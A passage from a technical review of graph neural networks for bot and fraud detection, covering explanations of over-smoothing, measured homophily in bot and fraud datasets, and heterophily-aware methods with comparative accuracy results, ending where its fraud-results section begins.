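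But a deep GCN converges to features proportional to √(d + 1), not to equal features, and further GCN layers only rescale that pattern. A GCN can easily move away from equal features because its first layer turns them into different values for nodes with different degrees. The experiment shows how much a GCN can learn from the links alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether a collapsed GCN can recover.

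### Explanation 3: the training signal is averaged on its way back

In theory, a deep network could learn weights large enough to offset the convergence. Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, asks why ordinary training doesn't find such weights. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and passes the errors back from the last layer to the first. Each layer multiplies the errors by the transpose of the averaging matrix (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), so the errors are smoothed too. By the middle layers, they are close to the average error over all accounts, spread in a fixed pattern.

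Suppose half the accounts are bots, labelled +1, and the rest are humans, labelled −1. A very deep network gives nearly the same output for every account, and its last layer soon learns the best constant, 0. The errors then have size 1 but opposite signs for bots and humans, so they average to zero. The gradients nearly vanish in every layer, and training stalls before the network has learned to tell bots from humans. The errors also cancel when the classes are unequal. With one bot for every ten humans, for example, the last layer settles on −0.82.

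Keriven proves that, in a deep enough graph network, if the last layer's gradient is close to zero, the gradients of all the layers are close to zero too. He also constructs an MLP for which this fails, so the problem is specific to graph networks. He distinguishes it from ordinary vanishing gradients with an example in which the errors are smoothed but every layer's gradient keeps a size of 1. In his illustration, a 100-layer network trained on a graph of Wikipedia articles quickly got stuck at a high error.

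The proof assumes that representations converge in the forward pass, so it explains how over-smoothing ruins training more than it offers a rival explanation. It holds only if the weights expand the representations no more than moderately and the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU. It covers plain networks without residual connections or normalisation, so it does not explain why those remedies work.

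The number of layers the theorem requires depends on the shape of the network. All else equal, the two groups of ten accounts, with an eigenvalue of 0.983, need about 40 times as many layers as the line of three. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a two-layer detector.

### Explanation 4: what matters is whether the classes are separable

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica object to the focus on convergence. A classifier needs the representations of bots and humans to be distinguishable, and convergence does not determine whether they are. Doubling all the weights changes the Dirichlet energy but not the separability. Accuracy can also rise while the representations converge, as it does over the first three layers in the network of 2,000 accounts, where a measure based only on distances would indicate a collapse.

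This generalises the z-score argument and tests a remedy better than energy does. It accounts for Rusch and colleagues' GCN with a bias, which had healthy energy but poor accuracy. But it describes the failure without identifying its cause. Saying that accuracy fell because the classes became inseparable comes close to restating that accuracy fell. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica name vanishing gradients and overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, as other possible causes. Their experiment on Cora tracked two smoothness measures and did not separate these causes from one another.

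The four explanations can all be partly right, and they apply at different depths. Uninformative neighbours and class mixing can lower accuracy within a few layers, whereas the shrinking of values and the smoothing of errors build up over many. Published experiments usually change several of these factors at once. A clearer test would fix the weights' scale and the training method, vary only the number of averaging steps, and measure class separation after each. APPNP and linear models come closest to allowing this, because they can add averaging steps without adding weights.

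### When preventing it is still worthwhile

Rusch and colleagues argue that preventing over-smoothing is necessary but not sufficient for a deep graph network to work. The network cannot compute anything useful from identical representations, but it may still fail for other reasons when they differ. Among the models they trained on Cora, only G² both kept its energy constant and became slightly more accurate with depth. PairNorm also kept its energy constant, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32 layers.

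The argument matters when a task depends on distant nodes, as in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica's example of classes set by the distance from a particular node. Real examples are harder to find. Park and colleagues' GCNs with residual connections and batch normalisation did best at relatively large depths on ogbn-arxiv, Squirrel and Chameleon. They used cleaned versions of Squirrel and Chameleon, without the leak between training and test data. On the other datasets, many of the best results came from shallow networks.

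APPNP's results on citation data give some evidence that a wider reach helps. Klicpera and colleagues ran every model 100 times with different data splits and starting weights. APPNP beat a well-tuned GCN on all four datasets, by 0.3 points on Citeseer, 1.7 on Cora-ML (a variant of Cora), and amounts in between on the other two. The average distance between two nodes in these networks is five to ten steps, so a two-layer GCN uses only a small part of the network to classify each node. Distance may not explain the whole gain, because APPNP also keeps each paper's own prediction and separates the MLP from the averaging.

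Kormann and colleagues argue that even tasks that depend on distant nodes may not need many averaging steps. A network can add links between distant nodes, or use a graph transformer, which lets every node draw directly on every other. It can also gain depth from many trained layers that process each node separately, with only a few that average over neighbours.

For account detection, the choice between a deeper and a shallower network depends on how far from an account the evidence against it lies in the graph. None of the datasets in these experiments contains bots or fraudsters, so the results do not show whether a detector would gain from using information from up to six steps away instead of two.

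## Do bots and fraudsters really have mixed neighbourhoods?

In almost every public dataset, most of the accounts linked to a bot or fraudster are genuine. Bots and fraudsters are rare, so most of their neighbours would be genuine even if links formed at random. A more informative test is to compare a bot's neighbours with the share of bots in the whole network, or with the neighbours of genuine accounts. By those standards, bots and fraudsters usually link to their own kind slightly more than expected, and there is little evidence that they choose genuine neighbours in order to hide.

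### Bots on Twitter

In *BotSCL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured homophily on TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 separately for each class and each direction of following, counting only links between two labelled accounts. The table restates their figures as the share of bots among each group's contacts.

| Dataset | Contacts | Bots among bots' contacts | Bots among humans' contacts | Difference in points |
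|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 (56% bots) | Followers | 29.0% | 18.6% | 10.4 |
| TwiBot-20 | Accounts followed | 75.3% | 66.4% | 8.8 |
| TwiBot-22 (14% bots) | Followers | 16.6% | 12.0% | 4.6 |
| TwiBot-22 | Accounts followed | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 |

On TwiBot-20, bots are heterophilous among their followers, 71% of whom are human, but homophilous among the accounts they follow. On TwiBot-22 they are heterophilous in both directions.

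Humans on TwiBot-20 also mostly follow bots, so the 75% figure reflects which labelled accounts attract followers more than it reflects the bots' preferences. One layer of plain averaging over those links multiplies the gap between the class means by the value in the last column, read as a fraction. Averaging would leave about a tenth of the gap on TwiBot-20 and between 2% and 5% on TwiBot-22. The seemingly homophilous direction on TwiBot-20 preserves slightly less of the gap than the heterophilous one.

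The direction of a follow matters because a bot can follow humans without their approval but cannot make them follow it. If bots were hiding behind human contacts, this should show first in the accounts they follow. On both datasets, however, bots direct a smaller share of their follows to humans than humans do, at 25% compared with 34% on TwiBot-20 and 93.8% compared with 96.2% on TwiBot-22. Wu and colleagues attribute the low homophily on TwiBot-22 to the rarity of bots, but they also infer that bots actively tend to interact more with humans, which their own figures for humans do not support.

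A bot's neighbourhood also depends on whether the detector separates the accounts the bot follows from those that follow it. If the detector treats follows as mutual, following many humans makes the bot's neighbourhood mostly human. If it averages followers separately and three of a bot's ten followers are bots, that share stays at 30% however many humans the bot follows.

### Removing the links between bots and humans

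Wu and colleagues also tested how cross-class links affect accuracy by removing them from both datasets in steps of 10%. They used four models: a GCN, a GAT, BotRGCN, which has separate weights for each type of link, and RGT, which adds attention to that design. All four gradually became more accurate as the links were removed. With every link in place, their accuracy on TwiBot-20 ranged from 77.5% for the GCN to 86.6% for RGT, but they performed almost equally well once all the cross-class links were gone. Wu and colleagues suspect that these detectors differ mainly in how well they adapt to heterophily.

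The experiment measures the harm from links between classes, but it can't be used for detection because choosing which links to remove requires the true labels of both accounts, which a detector has to predict. It probably also overstates the harm. When every remaining link joins two accounts of the same class, a test account linked to a known bot must be a bot. Some of the gain therefore comes from label information in the edited graph, which may also explain why such different models performed about equally well.

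Comparing a graph model with an MLP on the same features avoids this problem. *HOFA* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2023) did this using 10% of the labelled accounts for training. On TwiBot-20, the MLP reached 78.6% accuracy and the GCN 72.9%. On MGTAB-22, a set of 10,199 Twitter users labelled by experts, the MLP reached 86.5% and the GCN 85.8%. Averaging over neighbours thus lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost six points on TwiBot-20 and by less than one on MGTAB-22. BotRGCN and RGT were also slightly less accurate than the MLP on TwiBot-20, but more accurate on MGTAB-22.

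Ye and colleagues also added links between bots and humans to Cresci-2015, the oldest of these datasets, while keeping the links within each class. In one version, class homophily fell from 0.98 to 0.38. The GCN reached 75.2% on this graph, while the MLP, which doesn't use links, reached 88.2% and RGT reached 96.6%. Cross-class links can therefore severely weaken a plain GCN without making the graph useless to other models.

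### Fake reviews, websites and payments

In the two review datasets, links mark similarities between reviews or reviewers, rather than connections that anybody chose to make. The Amazon dataset links users who reviewed the same product, gave the same star rating within a week, or wrote unusually similar reviews. In YelpChi, a fake review of a busy restaurant automatically has genuine neighbours because it is linked to other reviews of that restaurant from the same month.

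*Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports a homophily ratio for each type of link in these datasets and in a network of 13 million websites from the search company Baidu. The paper's formula covers all links, but the reported values fit only if the ratio is calculated for fraudulent nodes alone. About 85% of YelpChi's reviews are genuine, so even random linking would put around 75% of all links between reviews of the same class.

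*Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (Zhuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a class homophily of 0.436 for the transaction network T-Finance. Experts labelled an account in this network anomalous if its behaviour suggested fraud, money laundering or online gambling. Class homophily adds up how far each class's homophily ratio exceeds its share of accounts. Genuine accounts make up 95.4% of the network, so they can contribute at most 0.046 of the 0.436, and fraudsters must contribute at least 0.390. Adding the fraudsters' 4.6% share of accounts gives them a homophily ratio between 44% and 48%. The same calculation gives 10–13% for fraudsters in T-Social.

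| Network | What links two nodes | Fraudulent share of all nodes | Fraudulent share of fraudsters' neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | Same author | 14.5% | 90.9% |
| YelpChi | Same product and star rating | 14.5% | 18.6% |
| YelpChi | Same product and month | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Amazon | Same product | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| Amazon | Same star rating within a week | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon | Very similar review text | 6.9% | 5.3% |
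| Baidu websites | Visits from one to the other by a click | 7.5% | 40.9% |
| Baidu websites | Hyperlinks | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| T-Finance | Transactions | 4.6% | 44–48% |
| T-Social | Friendship of over three months | 3.0% | 10–13% |

(Amazon's 6.9% counts all users. The more familiar 9.5% leaves out those without a label.)

Fraudsters have mostly genuine neighbours in every row except the first, but in eight of the ten rows they link to one another more than their share of the network would suggest. In T-Finance they do so at about ten times the expected rate, perhaps because laundering money requires transfers between accomplices. In the other two rows, both from Amazon, the rate is only slightly below what their share would suggest. The comparison is approximate, because random linking would favour nodes with many links, and fraudsters may have more or fewer links than average.

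Other measurements broadly agree, with one exception. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *DiG-In-GNN* (2024) that genuine nodes make up 75.7% of fraudulent nodes' neighbours on average, so about a quarter are fraudulent. But *Improving Fraud Detection via Hierarchical Attention-based Graph Neural Network* (2022) gives an average label similarity of only 0.05 for YelpChi reviews that share a product and a month or star rating. If that is the fraudsters' homophily ratio, fake reviews are linked to one another only about a third as often as chance would predict. The two sets of figures may differ because one averages over links and the other over nodes. So whether fake reviews on Yelp are linked to one another less often than expected depends on which set is used.

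### What these numbers mean for averaging

When there are two classes and each links to itself more than its share of the nodes would predict, class homophily equals the gap factor, which is the fraction of the gap between the classes that one layer of plain averaging keeps. Assuming this condition holds in these datasets, one layer keeps 44% of the gap in T-Finance, 10% in T-Social, and 5% in both YelpChi and Amazon. In the idealised model, averaging helps if the gap factor multiplied by the square root of the number of neighbours exceeds 1.

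| Dataset | Gap factor | Average number of neighbours | Factor × √neighbours | AUC of a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Finance | 0.436 | 1,078 | 14.3 | 0.74 |
| Amazon | 0.051 | 740 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| YelpChi | 0.054 | 167 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| T-Social | 0.100 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The last column gives Zhuo and colleagues' results for a GCN trained on 1% of the labels. On the two datasets where the product is below 1, the GCN did little better than guessing. The product does not predict which of the other two datasets the GCN did better on, since performance also depends on how informative the nodes' own features are.

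Some of these networks are dense enough for over-smoothing to matter even with very few layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that their detector worked best with one layer and got steadily worse with two and three, which they attribute to over-smoothing. That explanation is plausible for Amazon, where an average user has 11,338 of the 11,944 users within two steps, and for T-Finance, where two steps reach 62% of the accounts. In YelpChi, two steps reach under 3% of the reviews, so class mixing is a more likely cause there.

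### Rarity, victims or camouflage?

In the Amazon and YelpChi rows based on products and ratings, rarity alone accounts for nearly all of the mixing.

Fraudsters and spam bots also have mixed neighbourhoods because they have to interact with normal users to cheat or spam them. Luan and colleagues describe fraudulent nodes as usually surrounded by the normal users they have cheated. This mixing would exist even if nobody had built a graph-based detector.

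Many papers on fraud and bot detection state as fact that bots and fraudsters camouflage themselves deliberately, by adding genuine contacts in order to look genuine. Zhuo and colleagues write that fraudulent nodes are often "strategically placed within benign communities". *Dynamic Neighborhood Modeling via Node-Subgraph Contrastive Learning for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters as submerging themselves among genuine users. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls the tactic interaction camouflage. None of the three papers measures whether the accounts made these connections in order to hide.

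Ye and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They grouped the bots in MGTAB-22 by individual homophily ratio and found that many had a low ratio and that a GCN detected these bots less accurately. They also show one bot that follows mostly genuine users. Both findings establish that some bots are hard to detect because of their neighbours, but they could have such neighbours because bots are rare or because they seek an audience. Even mass following may not be an attempt to evade detectors, since some of the people a bot follows will follow it back.

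Stronger evidence would have to separate these motives. Link timestamps could show whether operators add genuine contacts after a platform starts using a graph-based detector. Links that bring the operator no audience, victims or money would also suggest camouflage. The public datasets in the tables record who links to whom, but the homophily studies do not use the timing of links.

### Can fake accounts make real friends?

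Earlier research on fake accounts assumed the opposite. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) defends against Sybils, the many false identities that one attacker controls. It assumes that an attacker can create any number of accounts but can persuade few real people to trust them. The fake accounts then form a cluster with few links to the rest of the network, and a random walk that starts from a genuine account rarely enters it.

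Field data from Renren, a Chinese social network, contradicted this. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 100,000 fake accounts found by the researchers' own detectors and another 560,000 caught by the company. Very few had links to other fake accounts. The rest blended into the network of real users, and the timing of the links between fake accounts suggested that most were accidental. The sample includes only detected accounts, but it is large, and friendships on Renren required the other person's consent.

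An experiment on Facebook showed how easily bots can get real users to accept their friend requests. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) ran a network of automated accounts there for eight weeks, and the accounts' requests had a success rate of up to 80%.

These studies show that fake accounts can gain genuine neighbours and that their operators actively sought them. They do not show that the operators did so to mislead a detector, since an advertiser or data thief would want the same friends. The Renren pattern also does not hold in every friendship network. In T-Social, anomalous accounts have three to four times as many anomalous friends as expected by chance.

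### How far can the datasets be trusted?

Ye and colleagues list class homophily scores of 0.98 for Cresci-2015, 0.11 for TwiBot-20 and 0.21 for MGTAB-22, and interpret the decline as confirmation that newer bots disguise themselves among humans. But MGTAB-22, the newest dataset, has a higher score than TwiBot-20. Cresci-2015 combines genuine accounts with separately collected fake followers, which may be why it has few links between the classes. The decline could therefore reflect collection methods as much as bots' behaviour.

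The choice of measure also matters. For MGTAB, He and colleagues report a plain edge ratio of 0.92, while Ye and colleagues' corrected measure gives 0.21. The plain ratio is high partly because humans make up 73% of the labelled accounts.

TwiBot-20 contains about two links per account, far fewer than real users have, and only 5% of its accounts have labels. Its homophily figures therefore rest on the few sampled links that join two labelled accounts. Oddly, two thirds of the labelled accounts that humans follow are bots, which probably reflects how the researchers sampled or labelled the accounts more than whom humans choose to follow.

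In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that shallow decision trees using a handful of features came close to the best published results on most available datasets. Detectors trained on some datasets also performed poorly on others. They conclude that predictions depend heavily on how researchers collected and labelled each dataset, rather than on fundamental differences between bots and humans. A pattern of links in one dataset may likewise result from how the data was collected.

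Fraud labels have similar problems. Yelp's filter is proprietary, as *Let Relations Speak* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it takes a review's connections into account. If it judges all of an author's reviews together, the 91% homophily among reviews by the same author is partly a result of the filter. The Weibo dataset, which Yu and colleagues also use, labels accounts suspicious based on the timing of their posts, without direct evidence of fraud.

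Label errors can make homophily look higher or lower than it is. Random errors make the two classes' neighbourhoods look more alike, so real bots may cluster more than the data suggest. Graph models, which helped to label TwiBot-22, tend to give linked accounts the same label. If they mislabelled bots with human neighbours as human, the count leaves out the bots that mix most with humans. Even TwiBot-22's known error rate of about one label in ten could matter, because bots' and humans' contacts differ by only two to five percentage points.

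## Which methods cope with mixed neighbourhoods, and do they find more bots and fraudsters?

Graph models designed for mixed neighbourhoods find more bots and fraudsters than a GCN does, often by a wide margin. Their lead over GraphSAGE or a model that ignores links is much smaller, usually a few points. These designs mainly counter class mixing, which can occur in a single layer, although several of their papers call it over-smoothing.

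In this example, bots start at 1 and humans at −1, the classes are equally large, and all accounts have the same number of links. Plain averaging moves the bot with ten bot neighbours and 30 human neighbours to −0.46, on the human side of zero.

### Keeping an account's own representation apart

In a GCN, the bot's own value is one of 41 numbers in a sum and has a weight of 1/41. GraphSAGE averages the neighbours separately and places the result beside the account's own representation. Zou and Cheng (2025), in *Effective High-order Graph Representation Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, write a layer of this kind as:

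h′ = ReLU( W × [own h, average h of the neighbours] )

The bot enters this layer as the pair (1, −0.5), and W has a separate weight for each part. If both weights are one half, the bot ends at 0.25, on the correct side of zero. If most bots have mainly human neighbours, training can make the second weight, which applies to the neighbours, negative. Changing it to −0.5 moves the bot to 0.75. If the links carry no information, the second weight can shrink to zero, and the layer works like an MLP.

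H2GCN, by Zhu and colleagues, also treats accounts two steps away separately from direct neighbours and passes the representations from every layer to the final classifier. When the two classes are equal in size and accounts link mostly to the other class, most accounts two steps away belong to the account's own class. Looking two steps away does not help with rare bots that link to humans, because nearly all of those humans' other neighbours are also human.

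BotHP, by He and colleagues, adds a small network to an existing graph detector. The small network uses only an account's own features, so links cannot affect its output, however many humans a bot follows. An attention step then weights the two outputs separately for each account. Both networks first train without labels, by reconstructing hidden or corrupted features.

### Signed messages

A negative weight on a link moves an account's representation away from its neighbour's instead of towards it. GGCN, by Yan and colleagues, learns signed weights from the nodes' features. Ideally, links within a class would be positive and links between classes negative, but the signs are estimates because the labels are unknown. GGCN also learns corrections to the degree weights, which otherwise weaken the messages that an account with few links receives from well-connected neighbours.

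FAGCN, by Bo and colleagues, learns a weight between −1 and 1 for each link. Ye and colleagues adapted this for Twitter in their detector HOFA. For an account u and its neighbour v, the weight is:

α = tanh( g · [q_u, k_v] )

Here q_u and k_v are trained transformations of the two representations, and g is a trained list of weights. Unlike the softmax in an ordinary GAT, tanh can give negative values. The layer multiplies each neighbour's representation by α and a degree weight, adds up the results, and can mix in some of the account's original features. On links between labelled accounts, an extra training penalty pushes α towards 1 if the accounts belong to the same class and towards −1 if they don't. HOFA also uses an MLP to find the account most similar to each account, and links the two.

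If every link to the bot in the worked example has the correct sign, the 30 human messages of −1 count as +1 each, and the bot's new value is (1 + 10 + 30)/41 = 1. The bot keeps its full distance from the humans, and its noise still averages out over 41 accounts. Each wrong sign, whether positive on a human or negative on a bot, lowers the bot's value by 2/41, or about 0.05. The value falls to 0.80 with four wrong signs, 0.51 with ten and 0.02 with 20. Plain averaging treats every link as positive, so all 30 human links have the wrong sign.

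The errors are unlikely to be independent, because every sign depends on the bot's own features. If the bot has copied a human profile, its value is −1, so humans appear to be the same type of account. The table compares one layer of each method, assuming that the signs come from comparing the two accounts' values.

| Method | Clear features, 10 bot and 30 human neighbours | Copied features, same neighbours | Copied features, 10 bot neighbours only |
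|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.46 | −0.51 | 0.82 |
| Own value and neighbours' average, half each | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Unlike neighbours get a negative sign, or the model drops them | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last column, plain averaging detects a bot that its own profile would not reveal. Catching such bots is one of the main reasons for using the graph, and signs based on features alone remove this advantage. Trained models can do better than the bottom row, because the signs in later layers depend on representations that already include the neighbours.

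Signs also help less when bots are rare. With one bot for every ten humans, the human mean is −0.1, and plain averaging moves the same bot to 0.20. Correct signs raise it only to 0.34, because the human messages are so close to zero that reversing them adds little. About 60% of the original gap of 1.1 is still lost. A trained layer can shift the zero point before it applies the signs, but a model that keeps the bot's own value separate doesn't need that shift.

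BotSCL handles mixed neighbourhoods through supervised contrastive learning, a training method that pulls the representations of accounts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Wu, Yang and colleagues, who developed the detector, report that it outperformed earlier bot detectors and several models for heterophilous graphs on two bot benchmarks.

### Learned weights for each hop

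GPR-GNN, by Chien and colleagues, first runs an MLP on each account's features to get preliminary scores Z₀, as APPNP does. It then learns how much the average at each distance should count:

Z = γ₀ Z₀ + γ₁ Ã Z₀ + γ₂ Ã² Z₀ + …

The weights γ can be negative. In a network with two equal classes and a homophily ratio of 0.1, the gap between the classes is −0.8 times its original size after one step, 0.64 times after two and −0.51 times after three. If the weights on the original gap and these three are all 1, the terms largely cancel and sum to 0.33. With weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, they sum to 2.95.

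All accounts share the same weights, so the weights suit the typical account. If most bots in a network have bot neighbours, training will make γ₁ positive, and the bot with 30 human neighbours will still move towards the humans. These methods are also limited because fraud is rare. In YelpChi and Amazon, one step of averaging keeps only about 5% of the gap between the classes, so the later terms have little class signal to reweight.

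*Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer for Graph Fraud Detection* (Lv, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents MANDATE, a method designed for fraud that combines learned hop weights with a transformer, so that each account can also draw directly on distant ones. MANDATE computes one summary by averaging features along the links. For links where being close in the network doesn't imply similarity, it computes another by using an MLP to combine an account's position in the network with its own features.

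### Reversing the averaging

If averaging makes neighbours alike, undoing it should make them differ. Park, Heo and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Oversmoothing Through Reverse Process of GNNs for Heterophilic Graphs*, start from a GCN or GAT layer with a residual connection:

Y = X + h(X), where h(X) = σ(Ã X W)

The reverse layer takes an output Y and finds the input X that would have produced it. It starts with X = Y and repeatedly replaces X with Y − h(X). This converges to the right answer if h always shrinks the distance between two inputs, so the method rescales the weights W after every training step to guarantee that. The printed algorithm subtracts h(X) from the current guess instead of from Y, which appears to be a mistake. The classifier receives the outputs of both the ordinary and the reverse layers.

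Suppose W is 0.5, there is no activation function, and every bot and human has the same mixture of neighbours as the bot in the worked example. An ordinary layer then multiplies the gap between the classes by 0.77, and a reversed layer multiplies it by 1.30. If accounts link only to their own class, the ordinary layer multiplies the gap by 1.5 and the reversed layer by 0.67. Reversal therefore widens the gap when links join different classes but narrows it when they join the same class, so the classifier needs both outputs.

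Reversal prevents representations from becoming smooth, but they can still collapse onto a single pattern. In the line of three accounts with W = 0.5, ten reversed layers magnify the pattern (3, −4, 3) about 22 times more than the difference between A and C. With enough layers, this becomes rank collapse onto a jagged pattern instead of a smooth one. Park and colleagues still report better predictions on many heterophilous datasets and usable networks with hundreds of layers. Solving for X repeatedly in every layer adds considerable computation, however, and none of those datasets consists of bots or fraudsters.

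### Filtering suspicious links

CARE-GNN, by Dou and colleagues, removes neighbours that look different from an account before averaging the rest. A small classifier scores each account from its features, and the difference between two accounts' scores serves as the distance between them. For each type of link, the model keeps the closest neighbours, up to a certain share. During training, a reinforcement learning rule raises this share when the selected neighbours have become more similar to the account on average and lowers it otherwise.

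If the filter keeps a quarter of neighbours and the scores are accurate, the bot in the example keeps its ten bot neighbours and its value stays at 1. If the filter keeps half, the bot also keeps ten humans and its value drops to 0.05. The filter keeps the same share for every account on a given type of link, so no single share suits both this bot and a human with 40 human neighbours. Filtering doesn't help detect a fraudster whose neighbours are all genuine, because it can only choose among genuine accounts. If a bot has copied a human profile, the filter keeps its human neighbours and removes its bot neighbours.

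### Separate channels for each class of neighbour

PMP, by Zhuo and colleagues, keeps all of an account's neighbours but trains one set of weights for genuine neighbours and another for fraudulent ones. An ordinary layer applies the same weights to both, and the many genuine neighbours dominate training. Like GraphSAGE, PMP also keeps the account's own representation separate from its neighbours'.

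The channel depends on a neighbour's known label, so the model does not have to guess it. For neighbours without labels, PMP blends the two sets:

W_unlabelled = α W_fraud + (1 − α) W_genuine

A small network computes α from the account, not from each neighbour. If 40% of accounts have labels, the bot in the worked example has on average four labelled bot neighbours, 12 labelled human neighbours and 24 unlabelled neighbours. The 16 labelled neighbours go into the correct channels, and the other 24 all receive the same blend. If only 1% of accounts have labels, most bots like this one have no labelled neighbours, and PMP mainly adjusts how each account treats its neighbours as a group.

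*Dual-channel Heterophilic Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DHMP, which predicts whether each link joins accounts of the same class and splits the network in two accordingly. It applies a trained transformation W_f to the links it predicts are same-class and the complement, I − W_f, to the rest. DHMP doesn't need labels on the neighbours, but a wrong prediction sends a neighbour's message through the wrong channel, much like a wrong sign.

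### Does dropping links discard useful structure?

Zhuo and colleagues object that filters usually use predicted scores to decide which links to remove, so prediction errors accumulate in the graph. Lv and colleagues add that removing links is irreversible. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* argues that adjusting local neighbourhoods can help fraudsters hide, because the imbalance between fraudulent and genuine accounts magnifies the bias.

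The mix of an account's neighbours can also be evidence of whether it is a bot. If three quarters of a typical bot's neighbours are human, compared with almost all of a typical human's, the proportion helps to identify a bot whose profile looks genuine. A filter that removed every neighbour of the other class would also remove that clue.

The experiments give this argument some support. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, GHRN, which prunes links between classes, did no better than BWGNN, which leaves the graph intact and uses a filter that responds to differences between neighbours. Their AUCs differed by at most 0.004 on YelpChi, Amazon and T-Finance, and on T-Social GHRN scored 0.906 against BWGNN's 0.947. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing DHMP's channel for links between classes lowered its AUC on YelpChi from 0.918 to 0.824. But that version also lost the step that combines the two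 channels, and on Amazon it scored 0.811, below the 0.878 of an MLP, which uses no links, so the stripped-down models may have trained badly.

Removing the right links does help, as the BotSCL researchers' experiment showed, but they needed the true labels to find them.

### Over-smoothing claims in fraud detection

In *Graph Neural Network with One-side Edge Sampling for Fraud Detection*, Trieu (2026) claims that one-side edge sampling (OES) reduces over-smoothing. During the first 20 rounds of training, OES finds links that the model already classifies correctly and with high confidence, then samples a tenth of the most confident 1% to build a reduced graph. The paper's conclusion describes removing the sampled links, but the algorithm builds the new graph from them alone. At these settings, the network trains on either 99.9% or 0.1% of its links, which would have very different effects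 on smoothing.

His proof adapts the one for DropEdge, which removes links at random. It estimates how many layers a network can have before its representations come within a distance ε of full collapse:

layers = log(ε / starting distance) / log(sλ)

The symbols s and λ mean the same as in Oono and Suzuki's bound. Removing enough links breaks the network into separate pieces, which raises λ to 1 and so allows more layers. Trieu writes that λ decreases, but his inequality implies that it increases, and his conclusion follows from that increase. The argument guarantees little when only a few links are removed. It also doesn't apply to the finished model, because OES restores all the links after the first 20 rounds and never removes any during testing.

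The experiments classify transactions, not accounts, in simulated money-laundering data. They use variants of GIN, which adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. On the data with more laundering, OES raised the strongest model's F1 score from 51.0 to 59.5 and another model's from 35.32 to 35.35. Each figure is the average of only five runs, and scores varied by several points between runs. With 16 layers, the effect was largest for the plain GIN and negligible for the two more elaborate models. Trieu measured F1 and training error but not how similar the representations became, so the gains could come from random changes to the graph reducing overfitting, rather than from less over-smoothing.

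Zou and Cheng designed a card-fraud model, HOGRL, that builds a separate graph for each distance, so information from four steps away doesn't first pass through three rounds of mixing. It then learns how much weight to give each distance. They tested it on 1.8 million bank transactions, linking two transactions if they shared a merchant or receiver. A version with only ordinary layers did best with two layers and steadily worse with more, while the full model stayed stable and did best with nine. They attribute the decline to over-smoothing but didn't measure convergence, and class mixing or training difficulties could also explain it. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that distant neighbours can help detect fraud.

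HOFA mixes in original features "to prevent over-smoothing", but it has only two layers on TwiBot-20, where class mixing is the more likely threat.

### Results on bots

The table gives accuracy from two studies. Ye and colleagues trained on 10% of the labelled accounts, while He and colleagues used the official split of TwiBot-20 and 70% of MGTAB, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Model | TwiBot-20 (Ye) | MGTAB (Ye) | TwiBot-20 (He) | MGTAB (He) |
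|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, own features only | 78.6% | 86.5% | – | – |
| SGBot, random forest on profile data | 79.9% | – | – | – |
| GCN | 72.9% | 85.8% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 77.5% | 85.2% | – | – |
| H2GCN | 78.2% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| FAGCN | 80.9% | 87.4% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| RGT | 77.7% | 87.5% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| HOFA | 82.3% | 88.7% | – | – |
| BotHP (with RGT) | – | – | 87.7% | 91.5% |

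On TwiBot-20, HOFA beats the GCN by more than nine points, but it beats the MLP by less than four and SGBot by 2.4. SGBot is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it uses no links. Only HOFA and FAGCN beat it on that dataset. H2GCN and GraphSAGE recover most or all of what the GCN loses by averaging, but they do not beat the MLP.

HOFA's gain comes only partly from its signed messages. When Ye and colleagues replaced them with ordinary attention, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on TwiBot-20 and 1.5 on MGTAB. Replacing them with plain averaging lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on TwiBot-20. The added links to similar accounts raised accuracy by less than half a point on either dataset.

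BotHP improves on RGT, the graph detector inside it, by 1.2 points on TwiBot-20 and 1.7 on MGTAB. Without the graph detector, the remaining network, which uses only an account's own features, reached 85.6% on TwiBot-20, better than a GCN, and 87.3% on MGTAB. Removing the own-features network lowered the score by 0.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 0.8 on MGTAB. These losses are almost equal, although He et al. describe the loss as more pronounced on TwiBot-20 and take this as a sign that the network matters most under heterophily.

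Recall is a better guide than accuracy to whether a detector finds more bots. On MGTAB, RGT found 69% of the bots and BotHP 82%. In a test set of about 1,020 accounts, 275 of them bots, BotHP found about 33 more bots than RGT but wrongly flagged about 11 more humans. H2GCN found nearly as many bots as BotHP but wrongly flagged about 60 humans, compared with BotHP's 36. On TwiBot-20, the GCN found 92% of the bots and BotHP 94%. Most of BotHP's improvement there came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 80% to 85%.

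### Results on fraud

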